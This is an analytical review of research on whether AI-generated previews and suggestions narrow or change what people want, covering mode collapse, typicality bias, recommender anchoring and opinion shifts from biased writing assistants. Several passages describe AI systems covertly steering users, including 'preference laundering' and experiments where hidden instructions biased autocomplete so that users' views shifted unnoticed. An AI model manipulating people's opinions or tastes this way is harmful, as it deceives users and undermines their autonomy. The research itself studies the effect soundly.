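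The same knowledge makes it easier to steer people, because a system with detailed information about someone can predict which arguments and images will persuade them. Gârbacea warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want in a profitable direction while appearing to serve their wishes. Even a system not designed to do this could satisfy people's current tastes so well that they never encounter anything that might change those tastes, and some changes of taste are a form of growth. Gârbacea proposes letting users see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and making the system show them some variety. Pooled models also influence people, by pushing them toward majority norms, so Gârbacea sees the choice as one between kinds of influence.

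Personalization poses another problem for people who are still undecided. If a homeowner has only ever chosen among white kitchens, the system will record that they like white and show them more white kitchens.

### The best of a narrow set

Someone who compares four white kitchens can discover which one they like best, but not whether they would prefer a green one. An experiment by Delaney and colleagues shows how people can remain unaware of what they would prefer. In an online game, 646 people spent a budget on bread and ten imaginary fruits. Bread was always worth 65 points, and each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80. Players saw only a rough guess of a fruit's value until they bought some. Because the researchers set the values, the game shows how people could discover their preferences, but not whether real tastes work this way.

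After 20 rounds, only half the players had tried everything, and 86% had tried nothing new in the last three rounds. A third had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that really was better. Someone watching these players choose might have concluded that they knew what they liked. Players were most likely to miss fruits that appeared rarely or had a low starting guess. They corrected a guess that was too high when they tried the fruit, but had little reason to try a fruit whose guess was too low. By the end, their guesses for untried fruits were about 15 points too low on average. The loss was moderate, as players with 20 rounds still earned about 90% of the points they could have.

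This partly supports the case for previews. Players had to give up something else each time they tried a fruit, whereas people give up much less to try an option in a picture. People who don't use AI also see a limited range, perhaps a showroom and a few friends' houses. A disappointing set of previews can even help people notice what is missing. One participant in Han and colleagues' study was pleased to see people of different ages using a coffee machine, and then immediately wanted to see them in different places.

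But none of this helps with an option that the model doesn't show and the user doesn't think of. The objection therefore holds for people with rare tastes, unless designers deliberately include options for them. It shows only that people can stop looking too early, not that previews implant preferences.

### Telling discovery from implantation

Researchers could test whether previews reveal preferences or implant them by randomly showing some homeowners only white kitchens and others only green ones. Everyone would then see the same wide range of kitchens, have time to compare them, and rank them again some weeks later. The two groups should end up with about the same mix of tastes if people discover their preferences, but more people in the first group should still favour white if the first pictures implanted a preference. The wide range is essential because without it people in the first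 group might never find out that they like green. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden designed a market experiment to distinguish, in a similar way, people learning their underlying preferences from people adjusting their preferences to prices. The studies of Adaptive Prompt Elicitation and POET did not include such a test.

People may have a preference to discover in some choices but not in others. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman described asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing the one they had, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who were asked about the lost ticket first often said no, then changed their answer to yes when asked about the cash. Those who were asked about the cash first said yes to both questions. Both orders led to the same answer, as we would expect if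 people were discovering a preference. But when Kahneman confronted people with their conflicting choices in a problem about saving or losing lives, they had no idea which answer was really theirs. These were informal observations, but a homeowner could similarly discover which cabinet colour they prefer and still have no idea which handles they really want.

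## Whether models show a narrower range than people have

The worry about majority taste assumes that a model's pictures are less varied than people's tastes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt match. In the kitchen example, two random people want the same colour 36.5% of the time. If the model's match rate divided by the human rate is above 1, the model repeats itself more than people do, which is called mode collapse. A ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion, meaning that the model repeats itself less than people do. The outputs of a model that made only white kitchens would always match, so its ratio would be 1/0.365, or about 2.7.

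### How training can narrow a model

One common explanation of mode collapse starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It has two forms. If p is the distribution a model should match and q is what the model produces, then

forward KL = the sum over all outputs x of p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x))

reverse KL = the sum over all outputs x of q(x) × ln(q(x)/p(x))

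Both forms are zero when the model matches p exactly. The forward form is large when the model rarely makes something that is common in p, and the reverse form is large when the model often makes something that is rare in p.

Suppose 49.5% of people want a very plain kitchen, 49.5% want a very ornate one and 1% want something in between. A crude model cannot reproduce both peaks, so it must either make nearly all its kitchens plain or make the three types equally often.

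| What the model makes | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 98% plain, 1% in between, 1% ornate | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| One third of each | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Minimizing forward KL leads to the even spread, although a third of those kitchens are of a type that almost nobody wants. Minimizing reverse KL leads to the plain kitchens and leaves out the preferences of half the population, which is why many researchers call it "mode-seeking".

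GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the reverse form, which developers usually use when they train models with rewards, is mostly not to blame for collapse. The model in the example settles on one peak because it is too simple to have two. A large AI model is flexible enough to reproduce both peaks, so minimizing either form leads to an exact match.

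They look instead at what the training asks for. A developer starts with a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and has a way of scoring outputs, often a program that predicts raters' preferences. Training then maximizes

(average reward) − β × (reverse KL between the model and the reference)

The number β, the regularization strength, sets how firmly the penalty holds the model to the reference. A perfectly trained model would produce each output y with probability

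π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the probability of y under the reference model, R(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model makes ten white kitchens for every green one, and white ones score 0.1 higher. If β is 0.1, the trained model makes about 27 white kitchens for every green one. If β is 0.01, it makes about 220,000. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the reward difference multiplies the original ratio by more than 10⁴³. They therefore attribute collapse mainly to the size of the reward differences and the weakness of the penalty. A forward KL penalty changes the formula but does not remove the problem.

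If white and green score the same, the ratio of white to green stays at ten to one for any value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they want every good answer to be common. For previews it would be a success, because ten people prefer white for every one who prefers green.

In practice, equal rewards do not always preserve the ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. With ordinary training, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one of the runs, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. The formula explains this only if the model had favoured 1 overwhelmingly. Otherwise, the training process must have added to the imbalance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single output, which a KL penalty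 only counteracts, to the goal of maximizing average reward.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that an output's probability never falls to zero if it has some probability under the reference model. The proof is correct, but the probability can still be very small. If the probability of green is one in a million, someone looking at four pictures will almost certainly not see it.

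### Typicality bias

Some reward differences reflect real differences in quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, identify another source, typicality bias, which is the tendency of human raters to score familiar outputs higher than equally good unfamiliar ones. They relate it to psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and find it easier to take in. They write the reward as

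R(y) = (true quality of y) + α × ln π_ref(y)

The number α is the strength of the bias, and π_ref(y) serves as a measure of how typical y is. Putting this reward into the formula for the trained model turns the second term into π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the π_ref(y) already in the formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality of y/β)

When all the options are equally good, the last factor is the same for each and cancels out. This leaves the reference distribution raised to a power greater than 1, which makes common options more common and rare ones rarer.

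If α is twice β, the power is 3. For a reference model that matches people's tastes in kitchens exactly, this gives:

| Colour | Share before | Share cubed | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 0.125 | 80.4% |
| Wood | 30% | 0.027 | 17.4% |
| Dark | 15% | 0.003375 | 2.2% |
| Green | 5% | 0.000125 | 0.08% |

In this example, the chance that a set of four pictures includes a green kitchen falls from 18.5% to 0.3%, and the chance that all four are white rises from 6% to 42%. A slight preference among raters for what is familiar, combined with a weak penalty, is enough to cause both changes, even though the raters have nothing against green.

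To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of AI answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful on average, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two language models was used to measure typicality. This is good evidence that typical answers score higher, but weaker evidence of a bias, because the more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer. The estimates also come from text and use an average log-probability per word fragment, so they cannot be put directly into the formula to predict how many kitchens an image model will make white.

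### Evidence from language models

Zhang and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee and got the same one from all three. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this kind of repetition more systematically. They mostly used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and made 200 separate requests for each task. When they asked for a number from 1 to 5, with each equally likely, it gave the same number 94.3% of the time. When they asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of cases. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of cases.

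When Jang and colleagues asked the model to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it always answered A. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. The model was using the instructions, but only to pick the more probable answer every time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes outputs more random, would not have solved this, because some tasks would have needed a temperature of about 17 and the highest available setting is 2.

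Five other families of models also had favourite numbers from 1 to 100, but the favourites were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. People who use different models may therefore see different narrow ranges, which would weaken the argument that small influences on millions of users all push in the same direction. The coffee joke suggests that different models have the same favourite at least sometimes.

These tasks differ from previews, because people previewing a kitchen don't want a random one. Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o public-opinion questions and told it to answer as a person of a certain race, sex, age, education, income and political party. They ran each of 100 combinations of person and question 50 times. For 57% of the combinations, the answer never changed, although real people who share these six characteristics often disagree.

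The narrowing mostly happens after a model has learned from its main body of text, when developers train it to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of outputs that would have to change to match a target distribution. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, the error rose as follows:

- 23.6% before this training
- 32.1% after learning from example answers
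- 41.1% after learning from preferences between answers
- 44.2% after earning rewards for answers that a program could check

Typicality bias in comparisons between answers directly affects only the stage reflected in the third figure, and more than 40% of the total increase came before that stage. The error of the model Mistral-7B also rose, from 20% to 45%, although its developers describe no training on human preferences. Typicality bias is therefore at most part of the explanation, though the people or models that write example answers may also favour typical ones.

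### Evidence from pictures

Early tests of image models suggested a narrow range. In August 2023, Lim, Seth and colleagues asked DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Blue Willow for a nose, eyelids and a face "that embodies the pinnacle of cosmetic appeal" (*Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools in Cosmetic Surgery*, 2023). The prompts did not mention age, sex or skin colour, but all the faces were female, most or all had light skin, and none appeared to be over 50 or to have a body mass index above 20. The researchers point out that people who want facelifts or eyelid surgery are often older. However, they gave each model only three such prompts, and asking for the pinnacle of appeal invites a single ideal. All three models are now long out of date.

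A larger experiment removed people from the process. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected Stable Diffusion XL, which makes pictures from prompts, to LLaVA, which describes pictures. Each description, of up to 50 words, became the prompt for the next picture. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 very different prompts, at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 runs.

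One run began with a prime minister reading strategy documents before a military action. The pictures changed to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and finally to an empty, luxurious room decorated in red. Across all the runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". With more randomness, the pictures changed more between rounds but ended up with largely the same subjects.

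The models did not learn during the experiment, so retraining on users' picks cannot be why their outputs became generic. In *Visual elevator music*, Elgammal (2026) concludes that outputs become generic before retraining begins, and that retraining would only amplify the effect. But Elgammal also notes that details get lost whenever anyone turns a picture into words or words into a picture. In experiments going back to the 1930s, stories and drawings passed from person to person also drifted toward what people already expected.

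The loop exaggerates what a homeowner would experience, because it repeats any slight tendency 100 times, whereas someone who asks for a kitchen gets one picture per request and can object to it. Much of that tendency may also come from the descriptions. When Hintze and colleagues combined four image models with four describing models, the choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed from round to round, and the choice of image model for 0.2%. Each of the 12 groups, such as "natural landscapes and animals", can also contain a lot of variety.

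These experiments show what image models tend to produce when nobody corrects them. Neither Hintze and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues compared the pictures with what a group of people wanted, so the experiments do not show that the models' range is narrower than the range of people's tastes.

### Models that vary too much

Skobelev and colleagues did make this comparison, but for text. They gave four small language models questions from three large opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of respondents in the same demographic group. Three of the models repeated answers more than the respondents did, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The kitchen example with a power of 3 has a ratio of about 1.85, so narrowing of that size is realistic, at least for opinions. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, had ratios between 0.99 and 1.10, so its answers were about as varied as people's.

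Skobelev and colleagues also compared the structure of the models' programs with that of people's solutions to the same problems. Two models from Google's Gemma family were again too repetitive. Surprisingly, the two Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers, with ratios as low as 0.74, although one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, had been too repetitive on all three surveys. Whether a model's range is too narrow therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and a finding about survey answers or coffee jokes may not apply to kitchens.

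The over-dispersion may partly reflect mistakes. The human programs were all correct, whereas the models' programs only had to be readable as Python code, and there are many more ways to get a program wrong than right. An image model's kitchens could likewise be varied partly because some contain errors, such as a tap in the ceiling.

A ratio near 1 also doesn't mean that a model shows people what they want. A model that made 50% of its kitchens green and 5% white, with the other colours unchanged, would have a ratio of exactly 1. There was a similar mismatch in the surveys. For a typical question, at least about 32% of an untrained model's answers would have had to change to match the human ones, even for Qwen3.5-2B, whose variety nearly matched people's.

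### Repairing the range

A model that always gives the same answer can often give the alternatives when asked for them. When Jang and colleagues asked models for one answer at a time, using various prompts meant to correct the problem, the error stayed at 43% or more. When they asked for the whole distribution in a single request, it fell to 3%. On the opinion questions, the error was 22% when they asked GPT-4o how the public would answer, compared with 46% when they had it answer as 100 different people and combined the answers.

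Zhang and colleagues base their method, verbalized sampling, on the same idea. Instead of one joke, the user requests five, with the probability of each. If the model gives its most likely response, a request for one joke always produces the same joke, while a request for a list produces several. In the experiments in *Verbalized Sampling*, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and recovered about two thirds of the diversity that the model had before its later training. More capable models gained more. Asking for responses with a probability below a threshold, such as 10%, increased diversity further. A kitchen tool could use this to look for options that most people would not choose.

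Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list. When people rated how different two jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For poems and stories, adding probabilities accounted for more of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that verbalized sampling does about as well as, or worse than, asking for many answers. With one pair of prompts, 50 answers from GPT-4o had a coverage of 90% without probabilities and 84% with them. For a smaller Llama model, coverage was 89% without probabilities and 90% with them.

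A list also gives rare choices a better chance of appearing in previews. Four separately drawn kitchens will usually leave out green, even without any narrowing. A request for four kitchens in different colours would have to include green if there were only four colours, but people paint cabinets in dozens, so it could still be missing. Adaptive Prompt Elicitation and POET already use a language model to list alternatives before an image model draws them, so this method can work for pictures too. But someone has to build it in, because a homeowner who hasn't thought about colour won't ask for four different ones.

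In open-ended survey tasks, Jang and colleagues found that rephrasing the question made a model's answers much more varied, whereas changing only the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. Because users phrase their requests differently, experiments that repeat one prompt hundreds of times may underestimate the variety that a million users get between them, though these differences in phrasing don't widen the range that any one user sees.

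Developers can also change the model itself. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards for rare outputs that pass a quality threshold, so that the trained model should produce every good output equally often. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs gave both numbers at nearly equal rates. If applied to colours, the method would make a quarter of all kitchens green, five times as many as people want. The outputs would be over-dispersed relative to people's tastes, although a homeowner who has never considered green may be glad to see it.

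Skobelev and colleagues instead trained their four models on real people's survey answers. With more than about 3,000 answers, every model came within 10% of human variety on every survey, and the improvement held for respondents whose answers the models had not seen. Training on fewer answers could make a model worse. Qwen3.5-2B, whose ratio had started out almost perfect, reached 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. This approach also requires data on the right question. A company could easily collect thousands of kitchen preferences, but it would have to do the same for noses, logos and everything else people want to preview.

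### Whose majority a model reflects

A claim that models favour "the majority" can refer to the majority in at least three groups: the people represented in the training data, the raters, and the community of the person who asks for the picture. In the formula for the trained model, the reference distribution π_ref reflects the training data and the reward R reflects the raters. Neither term represents the community of the person asking, unless the developer happened to draw the data or the raters from it.

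The training data show what people photograph and publish, which can differ from what they want. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze attributes the stock subjects largely to the models having learned from pictures that people take. People who photograph lighthouses and palaces rarely plan to live in one. Pictures of kitchens may come from showrooms and property advertisements, which have to appeal to strangers.

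A model trained on raters' judgements may also favour an option that few of them would choose first. Skobelev and colleagues cite a finding that training on the pooled judgements of people with different criteria works like a Borda count, a voting system that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. Suppose 45 raters rank white first, wood second and green third, 40 rank green first, wood second and white third, and 15 rank wood first, white second and green third. With two points for a first place and one for a second, wood gets 115 points, white 105 and green 80. The model would learn to favour wood, the first choice of only 15% of raters, because all the others rank it second.

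Narrowing makes a mismatch with the user's own community worse. Suppose 60% of people in a town prefer blue kitchens and 40% prefer white, but the kitchens in a model's training pictures are 40% blue and 60% white. Without narrowing, the model would make 40% of its kitchens blue. With typicality bias and a power of 3, it would make only 23% blue, even though most people in the town prefer blue.

The surveys show signs of such a mismatch. The three repetitive models in the study by Skobelev and colleagues had higher ratios on the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, than on either of the two American surveys. The World Values Survey also had the sparsest data, so geography may not be the whole reason. Training on human answers reduced the gap there too, but only because the answers came from the countries surveyed.

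## Whether seeing options changes what people want or only what they choose

A homeowner who sees only white kitchens will probably choose a white one, even if they would have preferred another color. The second step in the argument is that the pictures also change what the homeowner wants.

Researchers have measured four things that bear on this question: the ratings or prices people give items, the things they make, their opinions on public issues, and which option they say they would choose next time. Only the last is close to a preference in the sense used here. None of the experiments below measured people's taste both before and after showing them generated pictures, so they provide only indirect evidence about previews.

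### Ratings and prices

*Coherent arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) found that arbitrary numbers changed the prices people put on products. Because later valuations were consistent with the first, an anchor can raise a whole series of prices without changing how the products rank. Suppose a high number leads someone to value a white kitchen at $24,000 instead of $20,000 and a green one at $26,400 instead of $22,000. They would pay 20% more for either kitchen and still prefer the green one. A picture of the white kitchen could change this preference only by raising the value they put on white relative to green.

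Recommender systems are a closer comparison, because they attach a number to a particular item. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments on how such numbers affect people's own ratings. The slides *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors* outline the first. Participants rated 105 television shows and later watched an episode of one. They also saw a rating from the system, which the researchers had set at either 4.5 or 1.5 regardless of the person's taste.

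Viewers' own ratings moved toward the system's rating, even though they had just watched the programme. In the third experiment, the effect within individuals was linear, so a system rating that was twice as far off moved people's ratings about twice as far. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that the number alone was not responsible.

The viewers may have liked the programme more, or they may have liked it the same amount and been unsure what rating to give it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, call the effect "preference pollution", but they define it as a change in the preferences people state. Companies treat those ratings as their customers' true preferences and train the next recommendations on them. A system that wrongly predicts a 4.5 therefore gets back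 a rating closer to 4.5 than the viewer would otherwise have given, and looks more accurate than it is. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, the same team warn that the effect also makes it possible to manipulate ratings.

A later experiment with songs suggests that recommendations affect more than how people use the rating scale. According to the Carlson School, the Minnesota business school where Adomavicius works, each extra star in a recommendation raised what people would pay for a song by 10–15%. But buyers may reasonably treat the stars as information about the song, and someone who pays more because they expect a song to be good hasn't changed their taste in music.

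Previews usually come without a score, which weakens the comparison. *Understanding effects of personalized vs aggregate ratings* (2016) found that personal recommendations and other people's average ratings had similar effects when shown separately. With lists of top recommendations instead, the bias may have shrunk or disappeared. A set of four pictures is more like such a list than like a predicted rating.

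People can also follow an AI's judgement when it isn't a number. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw an AI's answer. They switched to the AI's answer in about 33% of the cases where it differed from theirs, and interacting with a biased AI made their own judgements more biased. But they were judging what they saw, not what they liked. It can make sense to defer to a program trained to read faces, but homeowners have less reason to defer to one about whether they like green, since no program can identify their tastes better than they can.

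### What people make after seeing pictures

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) used generated pictures to study design fixation, the tendency to stick to ideas one has already seen. They gave 60 people with some visual design experience 20 minutes to sketch as many different characters as they could for a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot. Everyone first saw the same example, a robot with 14 distinctive features. Twenty then worked without help, 20 could search Google Images and 20 could use Midjourney, an image generator that made four pictures for each prompt.

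Two raters who did not know the aim of the experiment counted how many of the robot's features reappeared in each sketch. The researchers' estimates imply that a typical sketch contained about 24% of the features when people worked without help, 33% with Google and 35% with Midjourney. This is strong evidence that the AI pictures increased copying, but Google results increased it almost as much, so the cause may be looking at pictures of any kind.

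The evidence on variety is much weaker. The raters sorted all 277 sketches into 83 groups of similar designs, and the researchers counted how many groups each person's sketches covered beyond the first. Midjourney reduced this number by an estimated 25%, but the plausible range is from a 53% fall to a 17% rise, both approximate. Google reduced it by an estimated 33% or so. People made fewer sketches when they spent some of their time searching or writing prompts, which explains all of the fall for Google and part of the fall for Midjourney.

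Originality barely changed. For an average sketch by someone working without help, 86% of the other participants had drawn nothing of the same type, compared with 83% for someone using Midjourney. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call the difference negligible, though they are fairly confident that originality fell.

They also compared each sketch with the Midjourney pictures the person had seen just before drawing it. Across 82 sketches, those drawn after pictures with more features of the example robot tended to have more of those features themselves (correlation 0.56). This doesn't show how much the pictures contributed, because people chose their own prompts, and someone who already had robots in mind would both ask for them and draw them. Of the 117 prompts, 57% included the word "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox", and 44% of the resulting pictures showed humanoid robots like the example.

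One participant typed "goddess", a prompt unrelated to robots, and then drew three similar women's faces that closely resembled Midjourney's. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement", because the participant moved away from the example but then stuck to the AI's pictures. The main score doesn't capture this, because it counts only features of the robot. Another participant started with "dragon", went through eight sets of pictures and finished with an abstract design unlike the example, so seeing the pictures doesn't make everyone fixate.

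The researchers measured what participants produced when asked to think of many designs, but not which characters they liked. A person can draw one robot after another because robots come to mind easily, and still prefer owls. The result still matters for previews, because a homeowner who has just seen four white kitchens may find it harder to think of a green one, and so be less likely to ask for it.

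### Opinions after writing with an AI

Experiments with writing assistants recorded both what people wrote and what they thought afterwards. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. In two other groups, the language model GPT-3 suggested a continuation whenever the writer paused. Hidden instructions steered the suggestions towards the view that social media is good for one group, and towards the opposite view for the other. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for a new one or ignore it.

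Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side their assistant favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

The assistants changed people's writing more than their opinions. The difference between the groups' averages was about 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary) for the writing, but only 0.22 and 0.19 for the survey answers. Some people had evidently accepted sentences that they didn't fully believe, and those who finished quickly had the most one-sided posts. If the same is true of kitchens, judging people's tastes by what they bought after seeing previews would lead to overestimating how much those tastes had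 changed.

But people's opinions did change, and convenience cannot explain that, because agreeing with the assistant in the survey saved no effort. Jakesch and colleagues also doubt that the assistant convinced people with good arguments, because its influence should then have grown as they wrote, but it was about equally strong from the first sentence to the last. One alternative is self-perception, the theory that people without firm views work out what they think by looking at what they have done. Someone who has just written that social media brings people together may conclude that they believe it. Similarly, a homeowner who has picked the best of four white kitchens may conclude that they like white.

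Several members of this team then worked with Sterling Williams-Ceci on two further experiments with 2,582 people in all, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions in favour of testing, and others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before they wrote.

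People who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who wrote alone. This was also true of the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Self-perception explains their shift less well, since they wrote every sentence themselves, although the suggestions could still have influenced what they wrote.

The fixed list had less effect than the suggestions, so information alone probably doesn't explain the whole shift. But people may have paid more attention to the suggestions, which appeared while they were looking for something to write, than to a list they could skim. Previews, like the suggestions, appear while the homeowner is still working out what to ask for.

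The second experiment, with 1,097 people, provides better evidence that opinions changed, because the researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased AI assistant shifted toward its side, while the control group did not.

Few participants noticed the imbalance in the suggestions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". In the earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% noticed an imbalance when the assistant's suggestions matched their view, and 30% did when they didn't. Homeowners may be equally bad at judging whether previews have influenced them, so a survey that asks them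 could be unreliable.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected warnings to help because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. They told some people about the assistant's bias before the task and others immediately after it, but neither warning reduced the shift. Labelling a set of kitchens as typical might therefore not stop them from changing a homeowner's taste. A more charitable explanation is that a person who has encountered a good argument against fracking may still think it good after learning that the assistant withheld the arguments on the other side. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. A homeowner could likewise list a few colours before looking at any pictures, but the experiments didn't test this remedy.

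The researchers in these experiments deliberately biased the suggestions. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 86% of complete suggestions supported the chosen side, which is probably more one-sided than an ordinary assistant would be. But four white kitchens are entirely one-sided about colour, even if nobody intended it. The larger difference is that the experiments measured opinions, whereas a preview of a kitchen appeals to taste. An argument about the death penalty gives people a reason to change their minds, and most of them can't check its conclusion against their own experience, whereas a picture of a white kitchen makes no argument for white, and people can tell whether they like the kitchen.

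### Preferences after talking to an AI

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a preference. In two experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then had a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, assigned mostly at random and regardless of their answer, though people who waited more than three minutes for a human partner got the AI instead. Afterwards, they said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

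This looks as if the AI won people over, but the starting figures suggest something else:

| Conversation partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The share choosing AI rose by only about 2 points among people who talked to the AI, but fell by almost 17 points among those who talked to a stranger. Most of the gap between the groups therefore seems to come from people becoming more willing to talk to a human, although the wording of the two questions differed slightly. The experiments show that trying an option can make people more likely to choose it again, but not that AI is especially likely to have this effect.

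Much of the change looks like learning. After talking to a stranger, people rated strangers as 1.23 points less judgemental, on a 7-point scale, than they had expected. After talking to the AI, they rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected. They may have always wanted a sympathetic listener who wouldn't judge them, and changed only their expectations about where to find one. A homeowner who learns from a picture that green cabinets suit a small room changes their choice in the same way.

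People who had asked for a human but got the AI rated the conversation as no more empathetic or enjoyable than those who had asked for a human and got one, yet they were more likely to choose an AI next time. They may have found the AI better than they had feared, or got used to the idea of talking to one.

Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a study that lasted 28 days. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, they answered a survey about whom they would choose for talking about personal issues. They could pick both an AI and a human. Among all 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The results differed by topic:

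| Daily conversations | AI, day 1 | AI, day 28 | Human, day 1 | Human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People who kept to non-personal topics used the same AI every day and barely changed their answers. General familiarity with ChatGPT was therefore not enough, and people had to experience the kind of conversation the survey asked about. This fits the idea that they were learning from experience. It fits less well with Wei and colleagues' model of simple drift, in which people come to want more of whatever they see. But that model could still explain the result, because these people never saw the AI act as a confidant and so would not have come to want that from it.

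The study may overstate the change. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, fewer than 40% remained in the analysis, and those who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI had an extra reason to drop out. The groups also began at different levels, although the difference between topics remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers. They also acknowledge that they measured what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to in daily life.

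These results show that a preference can change within a month of ordinary use, which none of the other experiments could show. But the participants were choosing whether to talk to an AI, rather than choosing among options an AI had shown them. They also experienced what they were choosing, whereas a preview shows a homeowner only what a kitchen would look like.

### How long any change lasts

Most of these experiments measured people within minutes. Adomavicius and colleagues surveyed viewers immediately after the television programme, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. Even the month-long study took its final measurement as the daily conversations were ending. That study shows that a shift can last while people keep using the AI, but not that it continues after they stop.

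The period that matters for previews runs from the first pictures to the order. If a homeowner looks at generated kitchens in March and orders cabinets in June, a shift in preference that faded overnight would not affect the order, unless the pictures had already gone into the builder's plans. A shift that lasted three months could decide the purchase. The experiments on ratings and opinions cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

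The main evidence for stability over a longer period comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In November 2023, participants had written a few sentences about how they wanted AI models to behave. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 of them, from 52 countries, their old statements and asked whether these still reflected their preferences. Of these, 92% agreed or strongly agreed. Over the same period, the share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. If using AI quickly changed what people want from it, we might expect fewer of them to have agreed.

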